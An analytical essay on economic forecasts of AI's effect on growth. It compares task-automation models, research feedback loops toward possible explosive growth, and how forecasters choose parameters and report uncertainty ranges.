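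Bayesian Investor expects a break because it predicts that robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030. It forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. If robots could do general physical work, human labour would no longer be the weak link, and the elasticity between human and automated tasks would stop mattering much. The logic is sound, and Jones and Tonetti's model also produces explosive growth once machines do everything. The 2030 date is much less certain, because it extends AI's rapid progress on software and other cognitive tests to physical work, which those tests don't measure.

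### Why the two forecasts are so far apart

It is natural to suspect that GATE grows faster because its weak links are weaker constraints. The technical papers make this hard to check, because GATE describes them with a substitution parameter, ρ, instead of an elasticity. The conversion is

elasticity = 1 / (1 − ρ)

GATE's default ρ of −0.65 gives an elasticity of substitution of 1/1.65, or about 0.61. This is close to the 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues use, and about twice Jones and Tonetti's 0.3.

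Suppose AI takes over 30 percent of the tasks people do today, does them at no cost, and all displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. The table shows how fast total labour (the combined result of everything people and AI do) grows while this happens. At Jones and Tonetti's automation rates, automating these tasks takes about 21 years in private business and 8.5 years in computer manufacturing. In GATE's default run, it takes roughly three years.

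| Time to take over 30% of tasks | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 years | 2.5% a year | 3.5% | 4.4% |
| 8.5 years | 6.2% | 8.8% | 11.2% |
| 3 years | 18.5% | 26.8% | 35.2% |

Replacing Jones and Tonetti's elasticity with GATE's nearly doubles growth at either pace of automation, while replacing their slower pace with GATE's multiplies growth by seven or eight at either elasticity. GDP growth would differ somewhat from these figures because GDP also depends on capital, but the pace of automation still explains much more of the gap than the elasticity does.

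The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues supports this. By the start of 2030, AI does almost half of cognitive work, or about 30 percent of all work, and GDP growth is 15 percent. In GATE, growth at 30 percent automation is a little over 20 percent. The two models count automation differently, but with similar elasticities and similarly fast automation, they give results of the same order. In Jones and Tonetti's slower case, machines take over a comparable share of workers' remaining tasks by about 2040, and growth is still barely above 2 percent. GATE's result therefore applies to an economy that is automating quickly as it passes 30 percent, not to every economy in which AI does 30 percent of the work.

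The models also differ in how fast AI labour grows on tasks that are already automated. Suppose these tasks account for 30 percent of the value of all labour. If AI labour grew about 2.5-fold a year, as the computing power of AI chips sold does, total labour would rise by 25 percent in the first year at GATE's elasticity. In Jones and Tonetti's slower case, machines get about 4 percent better and 3 percent more numerous each year, which would raise total labour by only 2 percent.

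The elasticity matters more here, because it determines how long such a burst can last. If AI takes over no new tasks, growth falls from 25 percent to 15 percent in the second year and 3 percent in the fifth, as the tasks people still do begin to limit it. At an elasticity of 0.3, growth is 14 percent in the first year and 2 percent in the second. Fast growth of AI labour therefore can't sustain explosive growth unless AI also keeps taking over new tasks.

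What displaced workers do next can matter as much as the elasticity. In Jones and Tonetti's version of Jones's cognitive-labour calculation, AI takes over half of the work that labour does, equivalent to a third of the economy, and can do an unlimited amount of it, but GDP rises by only 18 percent. That result holds the output of every other task fixed, so the displaced workers contribute nothing. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were equally productive there, GDP would rise by about 78 percent with the same elasticity of 0.3. The actual gain would probably be between the two, since office workers can't all become electricians or nurses.

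Finally, the models make nearly opposite assumptions about investment. GATE's planner puts a quarter of world output into AI as soon as the simulation starts, because the future returns are so large. In Jones and Tonetti's model, people always invest 20 percent of output in capital and a fixed share in research, however profitable machines become. Actual investment fits neither model. The four largest spenders are investing much more because of AI, but still less than 1 percent of world output.

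A forecaster can improve on both models by replacing the planner and the fixed share with a spending path that companies could plausibly finance. That would make the early years of GATE's forecast much more realistic. The forecaster would still have to guess how much compute is needed to automate each additional task, and in GATE that guess largely determines whether rapid growth arrives in five years or in thirty.

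## Adding research done by AI

In both GATE and the model of Jones and Tonetti, research improves machines, and the extra output pays for more research. When AI does the research itself, this feedback loop is shorter, because better algorithms make AI better at research, so it finds even better algorithms. Progress could accelerate without new staff or money. It could also fade out, because each discovery tends to be harder than the last.

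### The ideas equation

Growth models with research mostly use some version of one equation for the growth rate of ideas:

g = ν × R^λ × A^(φ−1)

A is the stock of ideas, which economists usually measure by TFP. R is research input, such as the number of researchers, and ν is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ measures how much extra research raises the flow of new ideas. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. If λ is 0.5, they find only 41 percent more, which can happen when teams make the same discoveries. The parameter φ measures how earlier ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is below 1, a constant research effort produces slower and slower growth as A rises. The further φ is below 1, the faster ideas get harder to find.

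Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) compared growth with research effort in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* In their best-known example, doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by the mid-2010s as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, they estimated 1 − φ at 3.1, assuming λ is 1. At that value, research effort has to grow 3.1 percent a year, doubling about every 23 years, to keep TFP growing 1 percent a year.

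Such data can't separate λ from φ. If λ were 0.5, the same history would imply that 1 − φ is 1.55, but the ratio λ/(1 − φ) would still be about 0.32. This ratio is the returns to research, the number of times the stock of ideas doubles for each doubling of research effort.

The returns to research vary widely between fields. Over four decades, the number of chip researchers grew eighteenfold, or about four doublings, while chip density doubled about twenty times. The returns were therefore about five doublings of density per doubling of researchers. Ideas got harder to find in chips and in the economy as a whole, but extra research achieved far more in chips.

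### The threshold for acceleration

Suppose research input rises with the stock of ideas, so that R is proportional to A^x. Then

g = constant × A^(λx − (1−φ))

If λx is greater than 1 − φ, growth speeds up as ideas accumulate, as on the accelerating curve that Roodman fitted to world output. If it is smaller, growth fades unless something else, such as a rising number of human researchers, keeps adding to research. If those other sources add n percent a year, growth settles at

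g = λn / (1 − φ − λx)

At that rate, the boost from extra research, λ(xg + n), exactly offsets the rising difficulty, (1 − φ)g.

In the table, λ is 1, 1 − φ is 3.1, n is 3.1 percent, and growth starts at 1 percent a year.

| x | Growth after 20 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
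| 3 | 1.8% | 4.2% | 13% | 31% |
| 3.2 | 1.9% | 5.4% | 70% | infinite after 112 years |
| 4 | 2.5% | infinite | infinite | infinite after 48 years |

Raising x from 2 to 3.2 changes the long-run outcome from a gain of less than two percentage points to infinite growth, but the two paths are only half a percentage point apart after 20 years. As in Jones and Tonetti's model, a forecast of the next two decades depends little on whether x is above or below the threshold, unless x is far above it.

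x depends on whether people or AI do the research. When people do it, a richer economy can spend more on research, but researchers' wages rise too, so their number hardly changes and x is close to zero. Machines don't get more expensive in this way. If AI does all research and a fixed share of output pays for it, a 1 percent rise in TFP raises output, and therefore research spending, by 1/(1 − capital share) percent once firms have adjusted their capital. With a capital share of 40 percent, x is 1.67, well below 3.1.

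Even if AI did every research job, growth would not explode while people still did most other work. For growth to explode, capital would have to receive more than 68 percent of income, compared with 55 percent in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. This calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of one, and weak links would make the threshold harder to reach.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reach a similar conclusion from a review of growth models. Automating production would greatly raise growth under almost any standard assumptions, but automating research alone might not. The threshold is easy to pass when both are automated. If machines did all the work and 5 percent of income went to land, x would be 1/0.05, or 20.

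### Two models with opposite results

Korinek and colleagues include the ideas equation in their scenarios, but research adds very little to growth. Research spending rises from 3.5 percent of GDP in 2024 to 4.1 percent in 2030 with or without AI, so AI speeds up research only by making GDP larger.

In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas grows by 2.02 percent in the final year instead of 1.67 percent. (The model measures ideas by how much they raise the productivity of labour, so 1.67 percent corresponds to TFP growth of 1 percent.) By the start of 2030, the stock is only 0.6 percent above the no-AI path. If GDP stayed as far above its no-AI path as it is then, the gain in ideas would eventually reach about 10 percent, but reaching half of that would take about 13 years.

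A forecaster can safely treat general research as a minor part of AI's effect on growth over three or four years, largely because gains have so little time to accumulate. Even if AI had doubled all research effort in mid-2026, total factor productivity (TFP) growth would have risen from 1 to 2 percent a year, adding about 3.5 percent to TFP by 2030.

Unlike other research, research on AI can change how much AI does in the rest of the economy. Korinek and colleagues leave this feedback out and call their estimate of the research channel "likely a lower bound". In their model, new ideas make people more productive but don't automate anything, so any improvement AI makes to itself has to enter through the assumed rise in the gain per task. A forecaster who has already raised that gain to account for AI speeding up AI research would count the effect twice by adding a separate boost for it.

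*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops. In the technological loop, research in one sector makes research in others more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, where AI does all software research and 5 percent of the research in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity, meaning infinite growth, within six years.

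A simplified version with only software and hardware helps explain how 5 percent can matter. Suppose the AI research workforce is proportional to the efficiency of its software times the power of its chips. If AI does all software research and a share s of hardware research, and human effort stays constant, growth accelerates when

returns in software + s × returns in hardware > 1

If returns in hardware are five, as in the history of chip density, a share of 5 percent adds 0.25 to the left-hand side, so returns in software need to exceed only 0.75 instead of 1. With many sectors, the equivalent test uses a matrix of how strongly progress in each sector speeds up progress in every other. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above one. This eigenvalue is roughly the factor by which one pass through all the feedback loops multiplies growth.

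Anton Korinek is an author of both papers, so their results differ because of what the models include, not because of rival theories of growth. The simulation assumes that AI already does all software research when the six years begin. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Their result therefore depends on the pace of automation, which is uncertain and also explains why GATE differs from Jones and Tonetti.

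Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50 percent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, better chip technology about 65 percent and the production of more chips about 80 percent. These estimates draw on mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, who also co-authored the simulation, so they are not independent support for it. They do suggest that the physical loops, though slower, are more likely to sustain acceleration than the software loop, which can run without new factories.

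### Is software research above the threshold?

In the ideas equation, even fully automated research slows down if each improvement is sufficiently harder to find than the last. A machine able to design better machines would therefore not necessarily set off an "intelligence explosion", although the statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that it unquestionably would.

When only software improves, an algorithm that needs half the compute lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so x is 1 and growth accelerates if the returns to research exceed one. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that the usual test is whether the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs that produced it.

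Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make a rough estimate of the returns in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They assume that algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given capability, has tripled each year. The number of researchers and the compute for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so the returns are about one, which is the threshold.

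This value alone doesn't settle the question, because AI doesn't yet do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also ask how much research effort increases as AI becomes more capable. They measure capability on Epoch AI's index, where tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. For progress to sustain itself without more people or chips, those seven points must triple research effort, which means an increase of about 15 percent per point.

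The actual figure appears to be lower. Engineers at Anthropic estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues assume no gain in early 2025 and count 16 index points of progress since then, which gives a productivity gain of 9 percent per point. They conclude that the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

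Their fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it covers only work done by people. By one estimate they cite, salaries have been about a third of the cost of developing a model. If each 1 percent gain in staff productivity therefore raises research effort by about a third of a percent, a fourfold gain raises it by only 59 percent, or 3 percent per point. But the gain may not have been spread evenly over the 16 points. If it all came in the last 8, the recent rate would be 19 percent per point before adjusting for the salary share, which is above the threshold.

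The threshold is just as uncertain. Estimates of yearly progress in algorithms range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold, depending on the scale of the models and how much of the training process each estimate covers. At 10-fold, with the same growth in inputs, the returns to research would be 2.1 and the required gain would fall to about 7 percent per point, so the 9 percent estimate would be enough. The available data are therefore consistent with a loop that dies out and with one that already sustains itself, though the discount for salaries makes dying out more likely today.

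### What nobody has measured

The missing data are mostly inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues list three main gaps:

- how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing at the leading companies, since outside estimates of training compute have become unreliable for models released after 2024;
- how companies divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers;
- how much AI contributes to research, for example the share of technical advances it produces.

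The second gap matters because a shortage of one input could hold back the rest. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research compute for experiments and other work that did not go directly into a released model. If AI can propose ten times as many experiments but the company can run only the usual number, research may hardly speed up. Estimates of how well extra labour can replace experimental compute are inconclusive. A randomised trial that gave teams different amounts of labour and compute would provide the best evidence, but it would be expensive. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

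Spending data would give another estimate of how strongly research effort responds to AI capability. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, this response equals the share of research spending used to run AI researchers, multiplied by an exponent measuring how far improving AI can substitute for running more copies of it. Older estimates put that exponent between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach the 15 percent threshold, companies would have to spend at least half their research budgets on running AI. At the low end of the range, even spending the entire budget this way would not be enough.

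Even complete data on this ratio would leave the speed of an acceleration uncertain. The returns to research determine whether the loop passes the threshold, but λ also affects how fast growth accelerates. Halving both λ and 1 − φ leaves their ratio unchanged, but growth then accelerates half as fast from the same starting rate.

### What laboratories report

Cunningham and colleagues bring together several measures of automated research that AI companies published in 2026. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

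OpenAI's figure comes closest to the missing spending data, but it gives only the growth of the share, not its size. The share must have started at 1 percent or less, since it can't exceed 100 percent. It could have risen from 0.01 to 1 percent or from 0.5 to 50 percent, and these would have very different implications for the threshold. The figure also covers only compute, not the whole research budget.

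The share of research done by AI, even if known exactly, is not the parameter used in the models. Suppose AI does half of researchers' work instantly and at no cost, and human time is the only limit. Research effort then doubles. But if AI's share stays at half, making the AI better adds nothing more, so x is zero. With the economy-wide returns of 0.32, the doubling would eventually raise the stock of ideas by 25 percent, a level effect.

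The models need a figure for how much research effort rises with each step in capability. If one more index point raises AI's share of the work from 50 to 55 percent, people have 45 percent of the work left instead of 50, and research effort rises 11 percent, which is below the 15 percent threshold. If the point raises the share from 80 to 85 percent, effort rises 33 percent, more than twice the threshold. Two companies could therefore report the same five-percentage-point rise in AI's share while one is below the threshold and the other is above it.

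A share also combines two ways for AI to improve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Increasing the second is like adding researchers of the same ability. In a simple model without this distinction, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's work on its first GPT models. That is implausible, so greater efficiency can't fully make up for a lack of the judgement a task requires.

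Measures of code are also limited because one line can contribute more to progress than another. Eight times as much code might include many failed experiments or small improvements that nobody would have paid a person to write.

### From better algorithms to GDP

Faster AI research raises economic growth only if the resulting models are more useful outside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output in the rest of the economy. If AI keeps improving fastest at work that a computer can check, such as making training code run faster, gains in algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while GDP growth hardly changes.

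Weak links could also limit progress in algorithms to short bursts. Suppose training a model takes two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that process's compute use to zero would double overall efficiency, but progress would then stall until AI could improve the other.

Cunningham and colleagues expect narrow capabilities to accelerate sooner than broad ones. The six-year result is therefore better evidence of what could happen once AI research is fully automated than of how GDP will change by 2032.

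## Leaving one parameter free and reporting a range

A growth model can have a dozen uncertain parameters, and listing the result for every combination would make a forecast unreadable. Some forecasters therefore fix every parameter except one technology parameter, which represents AI. They set most of the fixed parameters from past data and pick a low, a middle and a high value for the technology parameter. They then run the model once with each value and report the lowest and highest of the three resulting growth rates as the forecast range.

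The procedure is easy to follow, and a reader who prefers a different value can rerun the model. But the range covers uncertainty about only one parameter, and it is only as reliable as the reasons for that parameter's upper and lower limits.

### A model with one parameter for AI

Nachtrieb (2026), in *Equations of Motion for an Economy*, builds a model that suits this procedure. It starts from an accounting identity, in which output per worker (y) equals output per dollar of capital (η) times capital per worker (κ):

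y = η × κ

Imagine a firm with $200,000 of capital and $100,000 of yearly output per worker, so η is 0.5. For each worker, it pays $60,000 in wages and $5,000 in production taxes. Its capital lasts 13 years, so wear costs about $15,400 a year, which leaves about $19,600. With the same wages, the firm would break even at an η of about 0.40. Nachtrieb writes this break-even level as η*.

Four equations describe how an industry changes over time:

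1. growth of κ = β × (1 − f) × (η − η*)
2. dq/dt = γ × (q∞ − q)
3. dη/dt = (η_new − η) × (1/τ + g)
4. dη_new/dt = μ × (η* − η_new) + φ × η_new

In the first equation, f is the tax share and β measures how strongly firms invest when they have cash to spare. With a β of 0.185, Nachtrieb's estimate for manufacturing, the example firm's capital per worker grows 1.8 percent a year. In the second equation, wages stay in line with output because labour's share of output (q) moves at speed γ towards a long-run level (q∞).

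The third equation describes newly bought capital, which produces η_new of output per dollar. As firms replace machines that last τ years and add more at the rate g, the average η moves towards η_new. If η_new is 0.45, the example firm's η falls about 1 percent a year, so its output per worker grows only 0.9 percent.

AI enters through the fourth equation. Nachtrieb associates μ with capital getting cheaper and φ (unrelated to the φ in the ideas equation) with capital getting more productive per dollar. If vans become cheap relative to drivers' wages, a delivery firm may buy extra vans for its quieter routes. Each dollar spent on vans then delivers fewer parcels, until a new van barely breaks even. The speed of that decline is μ. If a new van could deliver more parcels for the same money, φ would be positive. With manufacturing's μ of 0.089, the example firm's η_new falls about 1 percent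 a year, and a φ of 0.01 would almost exactly cancel the fall.

Nachtrieb fitted the equations to 14 US industries from 1998 to 2023. Output per worker grew 1.9 percent a year, and growth in capital per worker accounted for essentially all of it. Nachtrieb concludes that φ was zero throughout the postwar period and that electrification, computers and the internet all worked through μ.

For the AI forecast, Nachtrieb raises φ to 0.01 in every industry from 2027, so that new capital gets 1 percent more productive per dollar each year. Growth in output per worker then reaches 2.4 percent by 2050, instead of 1.5 percent with φ at zero. Nachtrieb describes this as nearly doubling growth within one capital lifetime, which is about 13 years. That overstates both the size and the speed of the increase, because growth rises by 60 percent and 2050 is 23 years after 2027. The 1.5 percent baseline is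 also lower than the past growth rate of 1.9 percent, which the forecast exceeds by 0.5 points rather than 0.9.

Nachtrieb tries only one positive value of φ. A forecaster who wanted a range might let φ vary from 0 to 0.02. If its effect on growth is roughly proportional, growth would range from 1.5 to 3.3 percent.

### What a parameter of zero can show

The evidence that φ was zero is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Nachtrieb counts the value as well measured in only six of the 14 industries. Even the narrowest intervals, for manufacturing and utilities, run from 0 to 0.052, so φ could have been 0.01 all along. For transport, the best estimate is 7.9, which would mean that new capital becomes many times more productive every year. That absurd estimate shows how little 25 years of data constrain the parameter. Nachtrieb also reports a 75-year check for manufacturing and finance, but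 those data start in 1948, after most US factories had electrified.

Even if φ really was zero, past technology could still have contributed a lot to growth. In standard growth theory, if technology makes workers 2 percent more productive each year, firms also increase capital per worker by 2 percent a year, so output per dollar of capital stays the same. Technology would then have caused all the growth without changing η.

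Jones and Tonetti find something similar in official data. In US private business since 1950, a related measure of capital's productivity fell 1.0 percent a year, while the equivalent measure for labour rose 2.3 percent. They attribute the fall to automation, which led firms to spread their capital over more and more tasks, leaving less for each. Machines can therefore improve quickly at every task they do while capital as a whole appears to get less productive.

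AI could do the same. In Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario, AI raises the capital stock by more than it raises GDP, so output per dollar of capital ends up about 5 percent lower than without AI. Nachtrieb proposes testing whether φ has turned positive by looking for an upward curve in η in official industry data. In the substantial scenario, that test could easily miss a large effect of AI on GDP.

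So a φ of zero in the past doesn't imply that AI's effect will be small, and it doesn't provide an estimate of φ in the future. Nachtrieb names four earlier waves of technology, counting automation as well as the three above. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for events that have never happened, gives a chance of (0 + 1)/(4 + 2), or one in six, that the fifth wave will be different. That calculation treats AI as the same kind of technology as the earlier four, which is the point in dispute, and it doesn't estimate how large φ would be. The value of 0.01 is an illustration, so a range built around it would show how growth responds to φ, but not how likely any growth rate is.

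Positive values of φ can also conflict with Nachtrieb's assumption that new capital is never more productive per dollar than the existing stock, which implies that η can never rise. Where μ is close to zero, as Nachtrieb estimates for several industries, any lasting positive φ in the AI forecast eventually makes new capital more productive per dollar than the existing stock.

### Tuning the parameter to a known answer

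When past data can't supply a value, a forecaster can choose the parameter that makes the model reproduce somebody else's result. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, do this in a version of DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate. They let AI raise TFP growth as follows:

TFP growth = baseline growth + θ × extra AI output × A^(−β)

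A is the level of TFP, and β (unrelated to Nachtrieb's) makes further gains harder as A rises. θ sets the size of AI's effect. It has no natural scale and nobody can measure it directly, so Ye and colleagues adjusted it until AI raised TFP by 0.265 percent over the decade to 2030, which required a θ of 4.98. They set this target at half of Acemoglu's lower estimate of 0.53 percent because they wanted a cautious case and modelled AI's effect on capital's share of income separately.

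They based their high case on history instead of a published forecast. They estimate that three industrial revolutions multiplied growth by 2.5, 2.24 and 2.08, so they chose parameters that make AI multiply it by about 2.3. Growth per person in 2100 is then 4.1 percent a year, compared with 2.1 percent in the low case and 1.8 percent without AI.

The 4.1 percent is therefore an assumption run through a model. The 2.1 percent is slightly more informative because the equations extend a ten-year target to 2100, but its small size comes largely from Acemoglu. Ye and colleagues note that their low case, in which AI raises output per person by 4 percent by mid-century, is in line with other published estimates, but this is weak confirmation because they took the parameter from the same literature.

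Tuning is reasonable for Ye and colleagues' purpose, which is to find out how AI would affect the climate under low and high growth. They find that AI adds 0.1°C of warming by 2100 in the low case and 0.8°C in the high case, if climate policy stays weak. But their range of "2.1 to 4.1 percent" is based on published forecasts, so it isn't new evidence about growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* also builds scenarios on published forecasts, but it enters the growth rates from Goldman Sachs and Acemoglu directly, so their origin is easy to see. That paper's modest scenario and the low case of Ye and colleagues both largely repeat Acemoglu's forecast, so the three are not independent forecasts.

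### Carrying a range through a curved model

Converting even a well-chosen range for the parameter into a range for growth requires care. Suppose AI makes some tasks free, and a forecaster thinks these tasks are equally likely to account for 10, 30 or 50 percent of all costs. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, if all the freed workers and machines move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s)², where s is the share of costs that becomes free.

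| Share of costs that becomes free | Output multiplies by | Extra growth per year over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.1% |
| 30% | 2.0 | 3.6% |
| 50% | 4.0 | 7.2% |
| Mean of the three results | 2.4 | 4.0% |

The average share is 30 percent, which gives an output of 2.0 times the original, but the average of the three outputs is 2.4 times the original. The curve bends upwards, so moving from 30 to 50 percent adds far more output than moving from 30 to 10 percent takes away. A forecaster who runs the model only at the average share therefore underestimates expected output.

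The figure of 2.0 is the median, so output is as likely to end up above it as below it. If a higher parameter value always gives higher output, the median parameter value gives the median output, however curved the model is. The same holds when the forecaster converts output into a growth rate. Means don't have this property. The mean of the three growth rates is 4.0 percent, but an economy would have to grow 4.5 percent a year to multiply its output by 2.4 in 20 years.

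Whether to report the mean or the median depends on the use. A finance ministry estimating its expected tax revenue needs the mean, because a small chance of a huge economy raises that expectation. The median is usually better for someone who wants to know what will most plausibly happen. The mean can also be infinite. If one value in the range implies infinite output, as an elasticity of one or more does when some tasks become free, the mean is infinite however unlikely that value is. The same happens if part of the range passes the threshold at which research makes growth explode. In such cases a forecaster should report the median along with the probability of the extreme outcome.

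### Why the range is too narrow

In the example, output multiplies by 1.2 to 4.0, a wide range even with the elasticity fixed at 0.5. If the elasticity is equally likely to be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, there are nine possible results, from 1.2 to 10. The median stays at 2.0 and the mean rises to 3.1. Almost all the added uncertainty is on the high side, so a forecaster who fixes the elasticity mainly leaves out the possibility of a very large effect.

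The width of the range also depends on whether the parameters move together. Suppose the affected share, the diffusion share and the gain per task each have a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of two of their central values. If only one varies, the top of the range for their product is four times the bottom. If all three vary independently, it is about 11 times the bottom, since high and low values partly cancel out. If they rise and fall together, it is 64 times. Some of them probably move together, because more capable AI can help with more tasks, saves more on each and gives firms a stronger reason to adopt it. The two exponents in the ideas equation could also rise together, since AI may, as Coey suggests, help scientists build on earlier work as well as choose better experiments.

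Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many parameters at random, helps only if it varies the parameters that matter. Ye and colleagues ran their model 2,000 times to put a range around their emissions and warming results. They varied three parameters for AI's emissions and its help in adapting to climate change, but kept growth on one of its two paths. They acknowledge that the choice of path is a deeper source of uncertainty about warming.

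The spread of each input can also be too small. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* draws several inputs at once, including a growth rate with a median of 0.92 and a two-thirds chance of falling between about 0.62 and 1.37. The paper sets this range by averaging the uncertainty that each source reports, which leaves out how much the sources disagree. One of the four rates behind the median is 0.09, and it has a weight of one sixth in the average, yet the resulting distribution gives a rate that low practically no probability.

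A forecast of total growth, as opposed to AI's effect on it, must also allow for everything unrelated to AI. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes economic projections for the US Congress, gives a two-in-three chance in *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) that real GDP will grow between 0.5 and 3.9 percent in 2026. The equivalent range for average growth from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036 is 2.7 to 5.1 percent before adjusting for inflation, or about 1.2 points either side of the middle. Suppose a forecaster uses a one-parameter model to estimate a two-in-three chance that AI will add 0 to 1 point a year. If the two errors are independent, the combined range is 1.3 points either side (the square root of 1.2² + 0.5²), more than two and a half times as wide as the range from the AI parameter alone.

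### Checks for the reader

The most useful thing to know about a one-parameter forecast is how the forecaster chose the parameter's values. If they were estimated from data, the estimate should come with an interval, and the forecast range should be at least as wide as that interval implies. If they come from another forecast, the reader should judge that forecast's evidence. If they are illustrations, like Nachtrieb's 0.01, the result describes the model and shouldn't be given a probability.

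The fixed parameters also need checking, both separately and together. In Jones and Tonetti's accounts, machines still improve faster than workers if the elasticity is 0.1 instead of 0.3, or if the automation rate is half as high. But if both changes apply, their formula implies that machines improve slightly more slowly than workers.

The forecaster also holds the no-AI path fixed, and that path may already include some of AI's effect. CBO (2026) counts productivity gains from generative AI among the forces supporting US growth in 2027 and 2028, so adding a full AI effect to its projection would count those gains twice. Ye and colleagues faced the same problem because the growth projections in DICE draw on surveys that included experts on AI's economic impact. They treated the 2020 AI investment rate as part of the baseline and counted only the effect of investment beyond it.

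Few forecasters vary the equations, although changing them can affect the result as much as changing the free parameter. *GATE* lets users change the compute that full automation requires, the strength of the weak links, the returns to research and the cost of expanding capital. That is much better than varying a single parameter, but most of those changes leave the basic equations unchanged.

The example with free tasks shows how much one such assumption can matter. With the same elasticity and the same values of the AI parameter, output multiplies by 1.2, 2.0 or 4.0 if the workers and machines that AI replaces move to other tasks, and by 1.1, 1.4 or 2.0 if they stay idle, so the highest result with idle resources equals the middle result when they move.

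## Whether a single parameter clarifies disagreement or hides it

A forecast range produced by varying one parameter usually understates the forecaster's uncertainty, but the parameter can still help two forecasters find out why they disagree. It helps most when their dispute is mainly about the parameter's value.

### One formula and a tenfold gap

The best case for stating disagreements as parameters comes from comparing Acemoglu with Aghion and Bunel. Both apply the same product formula over the same ten years, but Acemoglu gets a total TFP gain of 0.66 percent and Aghion and Bunel get 6.8 percent. Differences in the formula's four inputs account for the whole gap. The MIT Stone Center lists the inputs side by side, and the last column here divides the gap among them.

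| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% |
| Share profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% |
| Cost saving per task | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.3 | 100% |

The last column uses logarithms because the ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. The affected share, for example, accounts for ln 3.0 / ln 10.3, or 47 percent. In percentage points, each contribution would depend on the order of the changes. Raising Acemoglu's affected share to 60 percent adds 1.3 points to the TFP gain if that change is made first and 4.6 points if it is made last.

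This split helps researchers decide what to study. Experiments with AI assistants mostly measure the saving per task, but even if both sides agreed on that saving, their forecasts would still differ sevenfold. Both sides would learn more from studying which tasks AI can affect and when firms find it worth using.

Readers can try this with the MIT Stone Center's online tool. It has a dial for each input and for the time horizon, and users can choose any of the published values or enter their own. Keeping all of Acemoglu's inputs except the affected share, and setting that to 60 percent, gives a TFP gain of 2.0 percent. The makers also invite users to send new studies for updates to the tool.

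A shared formula also helps readers see when forecasts rest on the same evidence. In Cunningham's list, the Penn Wharton Budget Model and economists at the International Monetary Fund both keep Acemoglu's assumption that 23 percent of the affected tasks are profitable to automate. That number comes from the computer vision study, so all three forecasts could be wrong for the same reason. Penn Wharton doubles the affected share to 40 percent and gets a gain of 1.5 percent by 2035. The IMF economists use nearly the same three AI inputs as Acemoglu for Europe and get about 1 percent, but over five years. Their yearly figure is three times Acemoglu's, mostly because of the shorter horizon, which the product formula leaves out.

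Even with a common formula, forecasters need to define the inputs in the same way. Korinek and colleagues use a diffusion share, while Acemoglu uses the share of tasks that are profitable to automate. These can differ because firms may use AI only some of the times they perform a task, even when automating it would be profitable. The tool has a button for switching between the two sets of definitions. In its modest scenario, the gain per task is expressed as a 35 percent rise in productivity, which is the same as a 26 percent fall in cost. Entering 35 percent as a cost saving would overstate the TFP gain by a third.

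### Different beliefs behind the same number

Two forecasters can also arrive at the same product from different assumptions about AI. Suppose one thinks AI can affect half of all work but firms will use it for 8 percent of that work by 2030. The other thinks AI can affect a tenth of all work and firms will use it for 40 percent of that by then. Both expect a cost saving of 30 percent and a labour share of 60 percent, so both forecast a TFP gain of 0.72 percent.

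Productivity statistics for 2030 could not show which of them was right. But if firms later used AI for every task it can affect, the gain would rise to 9 percent in the first case and only 1.8 percent in the second. A government would also want to know whether slow adoption or limited technology was keeping the gain small, because it can do more about adoption.

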